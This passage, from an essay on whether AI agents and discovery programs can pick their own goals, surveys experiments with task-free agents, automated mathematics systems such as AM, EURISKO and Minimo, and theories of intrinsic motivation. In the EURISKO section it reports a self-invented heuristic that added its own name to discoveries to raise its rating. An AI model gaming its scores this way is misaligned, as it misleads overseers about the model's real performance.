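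Past experience affected the agent's choices mainly when the agent failed to record it. If it didn't note that it had finished a task, it often proposed the same task again. Saving the task, the action and the outcome together produced the most variety. When users asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted in its next run, but it didn't save their advice and soon returned to the kinds of tasks it had proposed before. The study describes the agent's behavior without counting runs, so it is best read as examples from one small model.

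### Eighteen runs without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told agents, "You have no external task and can do what you want." He tested each of six models in three runs of ten cycles. The agent's final response in each cycle became a private note to itself for the next. The agent could otherwise only store memories and send messages to a human operator.

Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In systematic production, the agent set itself a project and worked through it. In methodological self-inquiry, it ran experiments on its own behaviour. In recursive conceptualization, it developed philosophical ideas about its own nature.

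| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one project, o3 started with the scent trails ants lay and came up with a trail that would repel ants instead of attracting them. It turned this idea into a search algorithm, wrote a program it could not run, and found four bugs by reasoning through the code.

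All six models received the same prompt, so the differences between them probably come from training. Szeider thinks the patterns most plausibly come from training on human text. The consistency within each model is partly to be expected, because he set the randomness of most models' output very low and ran each only three times. Grok, however, produced all three patterns even with its randomness set to zero.

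The prompt may explain why so many agents made themselves their subject. It described the agent as autonomous and existing in cycles, and an agent with only its notes and an operator to consult had few subjects closer to hand than itself. The prompt also included the instruction that the agent "must proactively choose what to explore", so the agents were still following an instruction when they chose.

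Much of the agents' experience was conversation with a person. An operator told one Gemini agent that the purpose was to see what "emerges" when an agent has freedom, and the agent then picked emergence as its first topic. An Opus agent gave up a comparison with Gödel's theorems after the operator challenged it. The one thing the Gemini agent learned on its own was to predict broader categories of action, which it began doing after it predicted that its next cycle would start with a message to the operator and found that it had started by rereading its notes.

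### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave agents a world to act in and didn't ask them to propose tasks. They connected the coding assistant Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island. The island, which did not exist when the model was trained, had platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received a written list of objects and their positions and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things.

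Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours on a separate copy of the island. Every hour, the software restored the island and cleared the conversation but kept the agent's notes. The agents built towers, climbed, laid out stars and letters, and used the ring as a basketball hoop. One made a rule that it couldn't touch the ground, then hopped around a circle of eight cubes. Another drew a different figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including a butterfly and a sailboat.

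Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour shows four signs of play: the agents invented rules, varied their activities when they returned to them, engaged in make-believe, and pursued goals that served no further purpose. They do not claim that the agents enjoyed themselves.

The prompt encouraged some of this, since one file described the agent as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Five further agents, with a shorter prompt that left out that file, took up a similar range of activities, so the description wasn't essential. But the agents still had a template for their notes, with instructions to record techniques and state what would confirm or refute a hypothesis. These instructions may explain some of their experiments, such as comparing throws made from the ground and in mid-air.

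Nobody told the agents to choose a goal, but whenever one stopped, a program sent it a message telling it to continue doing whatever it wanted. In earlier trials, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so the researchers introduced the hourly resets. Some agents in the main experiment still answered the message with a single full stop and did nothing.

Training made a large difference too. With the full prompt, five agents using GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6 did far less than the Claude agents. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported making a pattern on the ground. These agents also ran in different coding assistants, which may explain part of the gap. Although the island was new, the Claude agents mostly chose human activities that the model already knew about, such as basketball and constellations.

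Cloos and colleagues found stronger evidence than the other studies that experience helps. They gave 13 experienced agents and 13 newcomers an hour for each of four set tasks. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the newcomers. The experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. Both groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

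The model had not changed, so the advantage had to come from the notes. To check this, the researchers erased particular entries. The island starts with enough cubes for two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard creates more. Without its notes about this, one agent built two towers instead of six. Another agent had wrongly noted that placing blocks was unreliable, and it built taller towers once the researchers removed the error.

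Six agents also discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump picks up the speed of the jump and flies much higher. The island's designers didn't know about this effect, which an AI coding tool had added unasked while writing the simulation. Erasing the discovery from one agent's notes increased the time that agent needed to land a block on the highest point from 60 seconds to 19 minutes.

### Agents that can die

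The islanders had nothing to lose, since the software restored everything each hour. The agents in *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world, can die. Twenty of them start on a 50-by-50 grid, where they search for food, exchange messages, reproduce and leave texts for others to read. All of them use a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. An agent dies when its energy reaches zero or after 100 time steps, and at every step the software shows it how much energy and time it has left.

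The researchers varied how much motivation the prompt supplied. One version contained only the physical rules, one added minimal guidance, and one explicitly encouraged creativity and innovation. They ran each version five times, for up to 3,000 steps or until all the agents had died.

| Prompt | Average survival of the population, in steps | Texts written per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical rules only | 1,589.8 | 2.33 |
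| Minimal guidance | 1,671.4 | 5.31 |
| Encouragement to be creative | 107.8 | 9.62 |

Agents whose prompt encouraged creativity wrote a great deal but neglected food and hardly reproduced. No agent could live longer than 100 steps, so these populations barely outlasted their first generation. The agents had access to their remaining energy levels, but a few words of encouragement were enough to divert them from survival, whereas a hungry animal would normally put food first.

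This doesn't show whether the possibility of death changed what the agents did, because they could die in every version of the experiment. Testing that would require a comparison group that couldn't die or didn't know that it would. The closest available comparison is between scarce and plentiful food. Among agents that could see their previous 20 steps, populations with scarce food lasted 755.2 steps on average, while those with plentiful, evenly spread food lasted 418.6. Agents with plentiful food were also more aggressive than those in most other versions. Harder conditions may therefore have encouraged cooperation, but each version was run only five times and survival varied widely between runs.

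The agents' texts included greetings, food maps, shared guides and political manifestos. One read, "I will not be forgotten." A model trained on human writing could produce that sentence on learning that it would soon die, whether or not dying mattered to it. Most versions of the prompt also gave each agent personality scores, including one for dominance, so a text claiming territory may only reflect a high dominance score.

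What the agents found in the world also influenced what they wrote. They revised and combined one another's texts, and in one line of texts, early offers to cooperate developed into a detailed plan for sharing energy. When agents couldn't see existing texts, they wrote an average of 3.29 each instead of 5.31, and later texts built much less on earlier ones. Experience in the world helped determine which ideas spread, although the ideas were familiar from human societies.

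### Evidence of standards not taken from people

Neither behaving unlike people nor making a discovery is enough to show that an agent has standards of its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose potions differently from everyone in the human group, but it did so by picking the first item on a list, which is hardly a standard of importance. The agents discovered the mid-jump throw, which the island's designers had not known about, but they used it to throw blocks higher, an aim that people would easily recognise.

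Stronger evidence would require an agent that consistently ranked options it had never encountered. The ranking should not appear in its instructions or in a designer's formula. Neither people nor a fresh copy of the model, with the same training but none of the agent's experience, should be able to predict the ranking from a description of the options. Erasing the relevant experience should change the ranking. An agent could pass all these tests and still prefer worthless things, but it would be difficult to say that it had simply taken its preferences from people.

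None of the five studies provides this evidence. Cloos and colleagues came closest by erasing agents' memories, but they then measured the agents' skill on assigned tasks, not whether editing an agent's notes would change the activities it chose. The agent that drew a new figure every session would be a good candidate for that test, because it had wrongly noted that climbing was "a dead end". If it took up climbing after losing that note, its experience would have been influencing its choices, though only between activities it already knew.

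A harder test could use undocumented devices like the one in the overnight robot's building. Two copies of a language model would each spend a month with a different set of devices, then choose among devices new to both. If their choices differed, researchers could swap the copies' notes to see whether their preferences also swapped. If they did, and neither people nor a fresh copy could have predicted those preferences from descriptions of the new devices, human text would be a poor explanation for the difference.

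## Choosing problems in mathematics without a set goal

Mathematics is a good place to test whether a system can choose what to pursue, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the theorem was worth proving. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Silvère Gangloff describes an early method called the British Museum algorithm, which lists every statement that follows from a set of axioms, the assumptions a branch of mathematics starts from. People would call almost none of these statements mathematics, even though they are all true.

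AI has become very good at settling questions that people have already chosen. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) cites the announcement.

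Humans had posed both problems. Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, and mathematicians had long considered it one of the most important questions in their subject. Shortly before the Riemann proof, Gangloff wrote that AI had contributed to mathematics by pursuing fixed objectives within a fairly fixed set of concepts.

A set goal, such as proving a particular theorem, settles many smaller choices, because an intermediate result matters if it helps to prove the theorem. Without such a goal, a system has to decide which statements to try to prove and which new concepts to define.

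### AM and its hand-written rules

In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat's program AM, the Automated Mathematician, tried to choose problems in mathematics without a set goal. Lenat gave it incomplete descriptions of about a hundred elementary concepts about sets, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. He reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) that in one hour AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, including the natural numbers. It also arrived at the theorem that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way.

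Some of AM's heuristics suggested what to try next. Others rated the results for usefulness and "interestingness", according to Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. A concept could get a high rating for the number of its examples, or for its links to concepts that already had high ratings. AM then used the ratings to decide what to explore.

Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, explains how this led AM to prime numbers. When some, but not all, examples of one concept were also examples of another, one heuristic was to define the overlap as a new concept. AM found that some ways of factorising numbers were pairs, so it defined that group and examined which numbers belonged to it. These were the primes, such as 7, which has only 1 and 7 as divisors.

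Another of AM's heuristics was to restrict an operation to an interesting special case. AM restricted addition to primes, compared the sums with the even numbers, and proposed that every even number is a sum of primes. This is essentially Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from the eighteenth century.

AM's discovery of numbers depended more on Lenat. The program had one test for whether two lists were equal and another for whether they had the same length. It found that it could turn lists of the same length into equal lists by replacing every item with the letter T. A list of three items became T, T, T, whatever the items had been. Lenat named these lists of Ts "Numbers", and AM then defined addition and multiplication for them.

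Haase points out that the link between a row of Ts and the idea of a number came from Lenat's choice of name. Even if the name made no difference to what the program did next, the heuristic that produced the Ts could recognise only a few simple patterns in lists, and AM never managed to use it again.

### Why AM worked

AM stored each concept as a short test in the programming language Lisp. The test for a set of sets, for example, checked that something was a set and that each of its members was a set. AM could replace "set" with "list" in both places to define another sensible concept, a list of lists.

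In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat concluded that AM had been exploring short Lisp programs, not mathematical ideas. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so a small change to a short program often produced a meaningful concept. He wrote that this made AM's success look "more like a fluke". Once AM's definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page, the same kinds of change seldom produced anything useful.

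If this diagnosis is right, some of the relevance of AM's results came from its programming language. Anyone could read AM's rules for what was interesting, but much of the help came from a notation in which useful concepts were short and easy to reach. Lenat also gave little weight to AM's discovery of arithmetic, because AM had started with the concept of a bag, a collection that can contain repeats, which is a natural way to represent the numbers in a sum.

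Other researchers complained that it was hard to learn much from AM. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) called its techniques somewhat obscure despite its impressive performance. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later described the program as a success in its behaviour but a failure of method, because nobody had done the follow-up experiments that could show why it succeeded and where it failed. Lenat's diagnosis is plausible, but he wrote the program himself and made the diagnosis after the fact.

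### EURISKO

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could invent and revise heuristics as well as concepts. In mathematics, it started with about 200 concepts and evaluated another thousand over roughly 500 hours. It rated 200 of the new ones as interesting, and people who inspected them agreed. These 200 included 11 valuable heuristics, but none that was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that little was left for such a program to find in elementary mathematics because so many great minds had already explored it.

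EURISKO's ratings were also easy to exploit. One of the first heuristics the program invented soon had almost the highest possible score. Lenat found that this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. He eventually had to put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't change it.

EURISKO did much better in a war game in which players designed fleets of spaceships under about 200 pages of rules. Most entrants in a 1981 tournament brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the rules, and Lenat entered a very different EURISKO fleet the following year.

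Lenat concluded that automated discovery works best in areas that people have hardly explored, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a machine to work without human precedent. But in the fleet game, EURISKO could always judge a strange new design by simulating a battle and seeing which side won, an outside standard that pure mathematics lacks. Lenat also reviewed the results about every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win.

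### Graffiti and HR

Later programs relied on fewer rules. Graffiti, which Siemion Fajtlowicz developed in the 1980s, made conjectures about graphs (networks of points joined by lines). People supplied a large collection of graphs and quantities that describe them. Graffiti kept a conjecture if its earlier conjectures didn't already imply it. This removed redundant conjectures but could still leave dull ones.

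HR, a program by Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh, built new concepts from old ones using a small set of construction rules. It also proposed conjectures about these concepts and tried to prove or disprove them. Its designers supplied several measures of interest, which *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) restates as formulas for its own experiments. There, applicability is the share of known cases that are examples of a concept, and comprehensibility is 1 divided by the number of steps it took to build the concept. Productivity depends on how many other things the program has built from the concept.

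Suppose the program knows the numbers from 1 to 10. Four of them are prime, so primes have an applicability of 0.4. Even numbers score 0.5, and the property of being greater than zero scores 1. The simplest concepts would also score highest on comprehensibility. Primes might eventually score higher on productivity, but only after the program had chosen to build other concepts from them.

### Conjectures that are hard but provable

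A system can also choose problems by their difficulty, which doesn't require anyone to list the properties of a good problem. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) presents Minimo, a system that rewards itself for conjectures it can prove, but only with difficulty. A single language model both makes the conjectures and guides the search for proofs. The model starts with random weights and is not trained on any human text, whereas Absolute Zero, which generated its own programming tasks, started from a pretrained model.

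People supplied the axioms for one of three subjects: propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory, which studies operations that can be undone. They also supplied a formal language, the proof search method and the target of "hard but provable". The software blocks any continuation that would break the language's rules, so even an untrained model can write a well-formed conjecture.

When the system finds a proof, it calculates how likely its current model was to choose those steps. A two-step proof whose steps had probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4 has a likelihood of 1/8. The system labels the least likely 10% of proofs in a batch as hard and the most likely 50% as trivial. It then trains the model on these labels so that the model can aim for hard conjectures next time. As the model improves, old conjectures become easier, so it has to find new hard ones.

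At first, the system could prove only 10% to 20% of its conjectures in each batch. Poesia and colleagues used the failed attempts by looking for other statements the system had proved along the way. For instance, while trying to prove the conjecture 2 + 1 = 0, it might prove that 2 + 1 = 3. The software then treated the true statement as if it had been the goal. Without this step, the system drifted towards easy conjectures.

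Over five rounds of 200 conjectures each, the average proof in group theory grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 to 9. The system also got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and a game about natural numbers, though it had trained on neither. Practice on problems it chose itself therefore taught it something people consider useful.

The conjectures themselves were much less impressive. In group theory, e stands for the element that leaves everything unchanged, like multiplying by 1. An early conjecture was e = e. By the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was:

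For every g, if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

Multiplying by e changes nothing, and (g⁻¹)² is e by assumption, so the conclusion reduces to the trivial statement e = e. The proof took nine steps only because the system had to remove symbols that its own conjecture had added.

Poesia and colleagues attribute this to the system's fixed stock of definitions and axioms. The system can't save a theorem for use in later proofs or name a useful idea, so the easiest way to make a conjecture harder is to make it longer. A growing library of theorems and definitions might help, but the system would then need to decide what to add, which they suggest will require some notion of usefulness or interest.

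### Searching for the measure of interest

Tsoukalas and colleagues used a program to search for a measure of how interesting a mathematical concept is. Their environment, Fermat, gives an agent nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures. A small program scores each new concept, and the scores influence which concepts the agent builds on. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes these scoring programs. The software tests each one, keeps those that lead the agent to the most discoveries, and prompts the language model for variations on them.

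They tested two versions of the search. FunSearch is an existing method that evolves programs in this way. EvoAbstract, their own method, also stores useful pieces of the best programs for reuse. The table gives the average number of target discoveries in a 60-second trial. The agent started with one of three sets: zero, adding one, and equality; basic arithmetic; or a few elements of a finite field, a number system with only 27 members in this case.

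| Measure of interest | From zero and adding one | From basic arithmetic | In a finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Programs GPT-4o wrote in one attempt (average) | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

The GPT-4o result suggests that a language model may be poor at writing a good general rule for what is interesting, even if it can judge particular cases. GPT-4o's programs were on average worse than HR's simple preference for concepts that take few steps to build, though testing and revising the programs helped a great deal. EvoAbstract's small lead in arithmetic is uncertain because it comes from four runs with widely varying results.

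Starting from zero and the operation of adding one, the agent reached addition, multiplication and divisibility. When it started with basic arithmetic, it also reached powers and prime numbers. But it rarely found the target conjectures. The best scoring programs also overrated equality, which filled the theory with redundant statements.

All these results depend on what counted as a discovery. For number theory, the researchers took 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. They compiled a similar list of 67 for the finite field. The reward for each new item m was:

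r = 1 if m is on the list; otherwise r = 0

The search therefore finds a measure that helps an agent rediscover known mathematics. A concept nobody had thought of would get no credit, however important. Gangloff describes the measure as learned from the system's own exploration, independently of what people select, but this is too generous because the measure also depends on the list. Rediscovery is still a reasonable first test, since the answers are known. A harder test would be to learn the measure in one area of mathematics and see whether it leads to anything worthwhile in another.

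*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) considers a reward that would need less detailed human guidance. It notes that novelty alone is a poor reward in mathematics, where only some new states are interesting. One alternative is to reward progress on a broad, natural class of problems as a whole. For example, an agent could take on Diophantine equations, for which people usually want whole-number solutions. For any such equation, it would have to show how to find the solutions or argue that finding them is inherently hard.

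A new concept would then be worth keeping if it helped with many equations, whether or not it appeared in a textbook. People would still have chosen the class of problems, but they would not have to say in advance which ideas were important. This resembles the fleet game more than Fermat does, because the outside standard applies to the results and not to the method used to reach them.

### Predicting what mathematicians single out

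None of these systems shows how closely a measure of interest matches mathematicians' own choices. Gangloff tested this using Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for the proof checker Lean, which contains 237,115 human-written theorems. Contributors list 3,205 of these in the documentation as the main results of a file. Gangloff also used theorems that appear on four curated lists, including one of 100 famous theorems, and theorems that the library's documentation refers to by a name.

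The first predictor combined features that a computer can calculate as soon as someone has proved a theorem, such as the length of the statement, the length of the proof compared with the statement, the longest chain of earlier results it depends on, and how many areas of mathematics the proof draws on. The other main predictor was a language model, which was given each theorem without its name and rated it from 0 (a routine technical lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark).

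The scores below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a singled-out theorem above another theorem from the same field, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| How much later theorems use the result | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
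| All features available once proved | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All features and the language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single feature did as well as the combination. This is a problem for systems that rely on one standard, such as difficulty or proof length, because each has obvious exceptions. A routine calculation can take pages, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines.

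The features had an advantage over the language model because some of them describe the proof, while the model was given only the statement. When Gangloff gave the model the proofs as well, it roughly tied with the features on main results and named theorems and did better on curated lists. Gangloff attributes this lead to the model's knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and treat as landmarks. Using both predictors gave the best scores, which supports OMNI's approach of combining a language model's judgment with other evidence.

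Mathematicians' choices were also consistent. One set of weights for the features kept between 91% and 99% of the predictive signal for all three kinds of selection. It favoured theorems with a short statement and a long proof, a deep chain of earlier results and connections to several areas. Giving each field of mathematics its own weights didn't improve the predictions. The weights also carried over to another proof library, Metamath, where they predicted the list of 100 famous theorems almost as well (0.769) as weights fitted to that library (0.778).

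This agreement might mean that some theorems are interesting to any mathematician, human or not. It might also arise because the people who made these choices had similar training and learned to admire many of the same results. Gangloff accepts that the study can't separate these explanations, because everyone in it was a human doing mathematics today.

### Whether the judge was remembering

A language model judge could score well by recalling which theorems became famous. To check this, Gangloff had the judge predict which results authors had stated in their introductions, using 1,418 papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the release of the models in the study. The judge scored 0.702 on these papers, compared with 0.674 on papers from 2010 to 2018. If it had relied on recall of particular papers, it should have done worse on the new ones.

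This is good evidence that the judge can recognise an important result it has never seen. It doesn't show that the judge's standards are independent of human ones, since the mathematicians who wrote the new papers had presumably learned from the same tradition as those who wrote the old ones. The test also used ordinary research papers and compared each theorem only with others from the same paper.

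Somebody thought that every hand-written theorem in Mathlib was worth including, so a theorem there is also being compared with strong alternatives. An exploring agent has to sort through far worse material. Gangloff came closer to that situation by having a language model write dull variants of real theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions, and keeping those that a prover could prove. The judge picked out the real theorem in 34% of groups, compared with 21% for a random choice.

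A method based on the features scored much higher, at 55%, mostly because it could read the text that preceded the real theorem in its file, which led up to that theorem and gave the answer away. Without that text, the method succeeded 33% of the time, and even that small advantage seemed to come from recognising how the language model wrote its variants. Telling a major theorem from a minor lemma is thus considerably easier than choosing the best way to state a new one.

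### New definitions

Definitions give a system more freedom than theorems do, because they determine which theorems it can state. The judge was poor at predicting which definitions Mathlib's contributors mark as main ones (2,735 of the 43,306 written by hand), scoring 0.549. The features available in advance scored 0.609. A definition's later use scored higher, at 0.677, although for theorems later use had added nothing to the other features.

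A definition is valuable for what people can do with it, whereas much of a theorem's value is in its statement and proof. The definition of a prime number is very short, and it is hard to tell from its form how much of number theory depends on it. Gangloff also tried to predict which of 7,577 definitions would become the most heavily used over roughly the next two years. The features did not improve the prediction once it accounted for how much people already used each definition.

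These figures count against relying on a language model's initial rating of a new concept. Gangloff suggests that an agent should keep a new definition provisionally, use it to state and prove things, and then judge it by the results. A reward for compression progress would work similarly, since a good definition shortens many later statements and proofs. Either approach takes much more work than asking for a rating, and the agent would still need some way to decide which definitions to try this with.

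The judges in the study were open models from 2024, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, and were far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A newer model might recognise good definitions more reliably, but it would still be scored against what people had selected. If mathematicians had wrongly ignored a definition, it would count as uninteresting, and a judge that rated it as interesting would lose points.

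### Conjectures for other people to work on

Some systems now generate conjectures for mathematicians, and they too need a way to choose among the results. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) describes one called HypothesiX, which represents known conjectures as points in a mathematical space. It scores a new conjecture by its distance from these points, using a measure that accounts for how they are spread out. HypothesiX can propose something new, but the score depends on questions people have already asked.

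*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) uses a reviewing agent that can search the literature and run calculations. The agent stops work on a conjecture if it finds a serious enough objection. It also rates the conjecture's interest from 1 to 3, where 1 means few people would care, and its ambition on a scale that ends with a major open problem. These ratings require a language model to predict how experts would react, as OMNI did for an agent's tasks.

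A third system, COMPOSE, tries to generate theorems that future papers might state. According to Gangloff, its developers evaluate it by how well its theorems match later papers. This method has the same bias towards conformity as Jiang's comparison of research ideas with later papers.

A better sign would be if mathematicians with no connection to the system spent their own time on one of its questions, and the answer proved useful in other work. This would still rely on human judgement, but people would be reacting to the question after seeing it, and nobody would need to recognise its importance beforehand. It could also take a long time. The Riemann hypothesis has gone unproved for more than 160 years, and much of its reputation comes from what mathematicians learned while trying to prove it.

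## Whether an internal reward is the system's own concern

Suppose a machine proposed a question that mathematicians found fruitful, and they asked the machine why it had chosen that question. A truthful answer would probably be that the question had scored high for interest. If they then asked why the score mattered, the answer would refer to the people who wrote the scoring rule, though the question could still be an excellent one.

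The experiments with curiosity, novelty and human judgement are mainly evidence about whether a machine needs stakes to choose well. It is harder to test whether anything can matter to a machine without stakes, and much of the argument over that question is about where a system's goals come from.

### Asking a painting program why it paints

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017), in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, imagine people questioning a program that makes art. The program has to answer truthfully, unlike a machine taking the Turing test. Their main example is The Painting Fool, which Colton had been developing for more than a decade, hoping people would eventually take it seriously as an artist. At one exhibition it painted portraits, each with a commentary on how it had been made.

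If a visitor asked a painting program why it had painted a portrait in a certain way, it could truthfully reply that it had been reading a newspaper article, which set a simulated mood that guided its choices. But it was reading the newspaper because its programmer had told it to, and the programmer wanted it to have an interesting backstory so that it would appear more creative. The explanation is circular, because the reason for the creative behaviour is that it makes the program look creative.

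Colton and Michael Cook later found a way for software to invent its own colour preferences and keep them consistent. This answers one more question, but the visitor can still ask why the program has those preferences or why they need to be consistent.

An intrinsic reward can explain why a system acts as it does, but we can still ask why the system has that reward. In the Curious Whispers project, simple robots play tunes and listen to one another. Each robot seeks tunes that are moderately different from those it has heard, and it composes its own if its neighbours' tunes aren't interesting enough. Guckelsberger and colleagues ask why such a robot should look for new tunes instead of hiding in a dark room. Its designers chose a curve that scores moderate novelty highest, and it is unclear how hearing a moderately new tune helps the robot survive.

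Guckelsberger and colleagues are asking whether a program's goal is its own, not whether its tunes or portraits are good. They think people may reasonably deny that a program is creative in its own right if it can't explain its choices without referring to its designer.

People would struggle with this questioning too. A portrait painter might say that she loves faces, then trace that love to a teacher or to pictures in her childhood home. Guckelsberger and colleagues accept that human artists get their values partly from other people. So a chain of reasons that passes through another person doesn't show that the goal belongs to that person.

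### The goal at the top

Neuroscientists face a similar regress when they explain animal behaviour. If a goal explains why an animal is walking to a well, something has to explain the goal, and then something has to explain that. In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) call this the "homungoalus", a pun on the homunculus, an imaginary little man in the head who would need another little man in his own head. Giving the animal several reward functions adds to the problem, because another function has to decide which of them is active.

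Moreno-Bote and colleagues propose a single permanent objective, with temporary drives below it and specific goals below those. Suppose an animal's objective is to experience the widest possible variety of actions and situations. Dehydration would end that variety, so the animal gets thirsty when it is short of water, and the thirst leads it to choose one of two nearby wells. Once it has drunk, the goal and the thirst disappear but the objective remains. This reverses the usual explanation, in which animals explore to find things like water. They cite rats that preferred exploring a maze to staying in a home cage with free food.

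They also define an intrinsic reward more narrowly than most researchers do. An extrinsic reward depends only on the situation and the action, whereas an intrinsic reward also depends on the agent's policy, π, which gives the probability that the agent will choose each action. One example is:

r = −log₂ π(a|s)

Here a is the action and s is the situation. If the overnight robot chooses the cups half the time, choosing them again gives it a reward of 1 bit. If it chooses the device one time in eight, choosing the device again gives it 3 bits. The reward for choosing the device shrinks as the robot chooses it more often, so the robot's behaviour changes its rewards.

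But the robot can't change the formula, and Moreno-Bote and colleagues define the top objective as immutable. Their hierarchy solves a problem of control, because the animal needs no further goal to decide between drinking and exploring, but it doesn't explain why variety should be the objective. They suggest that survival could be the top objective instead, and list the choice between rival theories as an open question. Each candidate also has an absurd consequence. For example, an agent that sought only variety might never leave a roulette table that offered countless different bets.

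Any explanation of an agent's goals has to end somewhere, and it can end at a fixed objective. But an engineer could have set that objective, just as someone sets a thermostat's target temperature.

### Evolution as the designer

A defender of machine curiosity can reply that evolution gave animals their curiosity much as designers give it to machines. If a motive that comes from outside a system isn't the system's own, then a rat's curiosity isn't the rat's own either.

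There is good evidence that animals' curiosity is largely built in. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) compares this view with the psychologist Clark Hull's older theory that all motivation comes from bodily needs or from things an animal has learned to associate with them. Children start exploring very soon after birth, which leaves little time for such learning. Exploring also keeps its appeal when it doesn't lead to food or relief, whereas a learned reward loses its appeal once it stops predicting them. Rats will cross electrified grids to reach unfamiliar places.

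As Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, point out, the theory of reinforcement learning leaves the source of rewards unspecified. Singh and colleagues approached the question by separating reward from fitness. The agent learns from the reward and never receives the fitness score, which plays the part of reproductive success. The best reward function, r*, is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average:

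r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent's life when it learns from r in a randomly chosen environment, F(h) is the agent's fitness over that life, and E is the average.

Singh and colleagues tried this in a small grid world with two boxes, whose positions varied between environments. A closed box could contain food, which escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate. In the harder version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. They tested 54,000 reward functions. The table compares the best one with the best that depended only on whether the agent had just eaten.

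| Agent's situation | Best reward function | Best reward for eating alone |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box is half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box is half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A box is half-open only just after the agent opens it, so the best reward function makes opening a box less unpleasant for a hungry agent than doing anything else. Agents with this reward practised on empty boxes for half their lives, so they were ready when food appeared, and they ran between the boxes and ate from both. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box for it to close.

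Some reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat. The best reward function therefore has to balance playing with the boxes against eating. Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp computational line separates intrinsic from extrinsic rewards, since rewarded behaviour can lead to fitness more or less directly.

*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) found that the most useful kind of curiosity depends on the environment. It simulated agents with six different intrinsic rewards in networks of rooms and corridors. In some networks, many routes led back to one room, much as dying in a video game returns the player to the start. Agents rewarded for novelty discovered places fastest in these networks, because agents rewarded for information kept trying untested actions that sent them back. In networks where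 one room had many exits, agents rewarded for information learned the layout more accurately than those rewarded for novelty, because the novelty seekers avoided returning to that room.

Across 135 types of environment, information was generally the best reward for discovering places and learning the layout, and novelty was the best for visiting all places evenly. A mixture of the two came close to the best result on every measure. It also did well when agents had to find a hidden reward, including one that appeared only after 2,000 steps. If evolution favours the rewards that work best, it should give animals a form of curiosity that suits the places they live in, much as an engineer tests several rewards and keeps the best.

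### What the comparison with evolution proves

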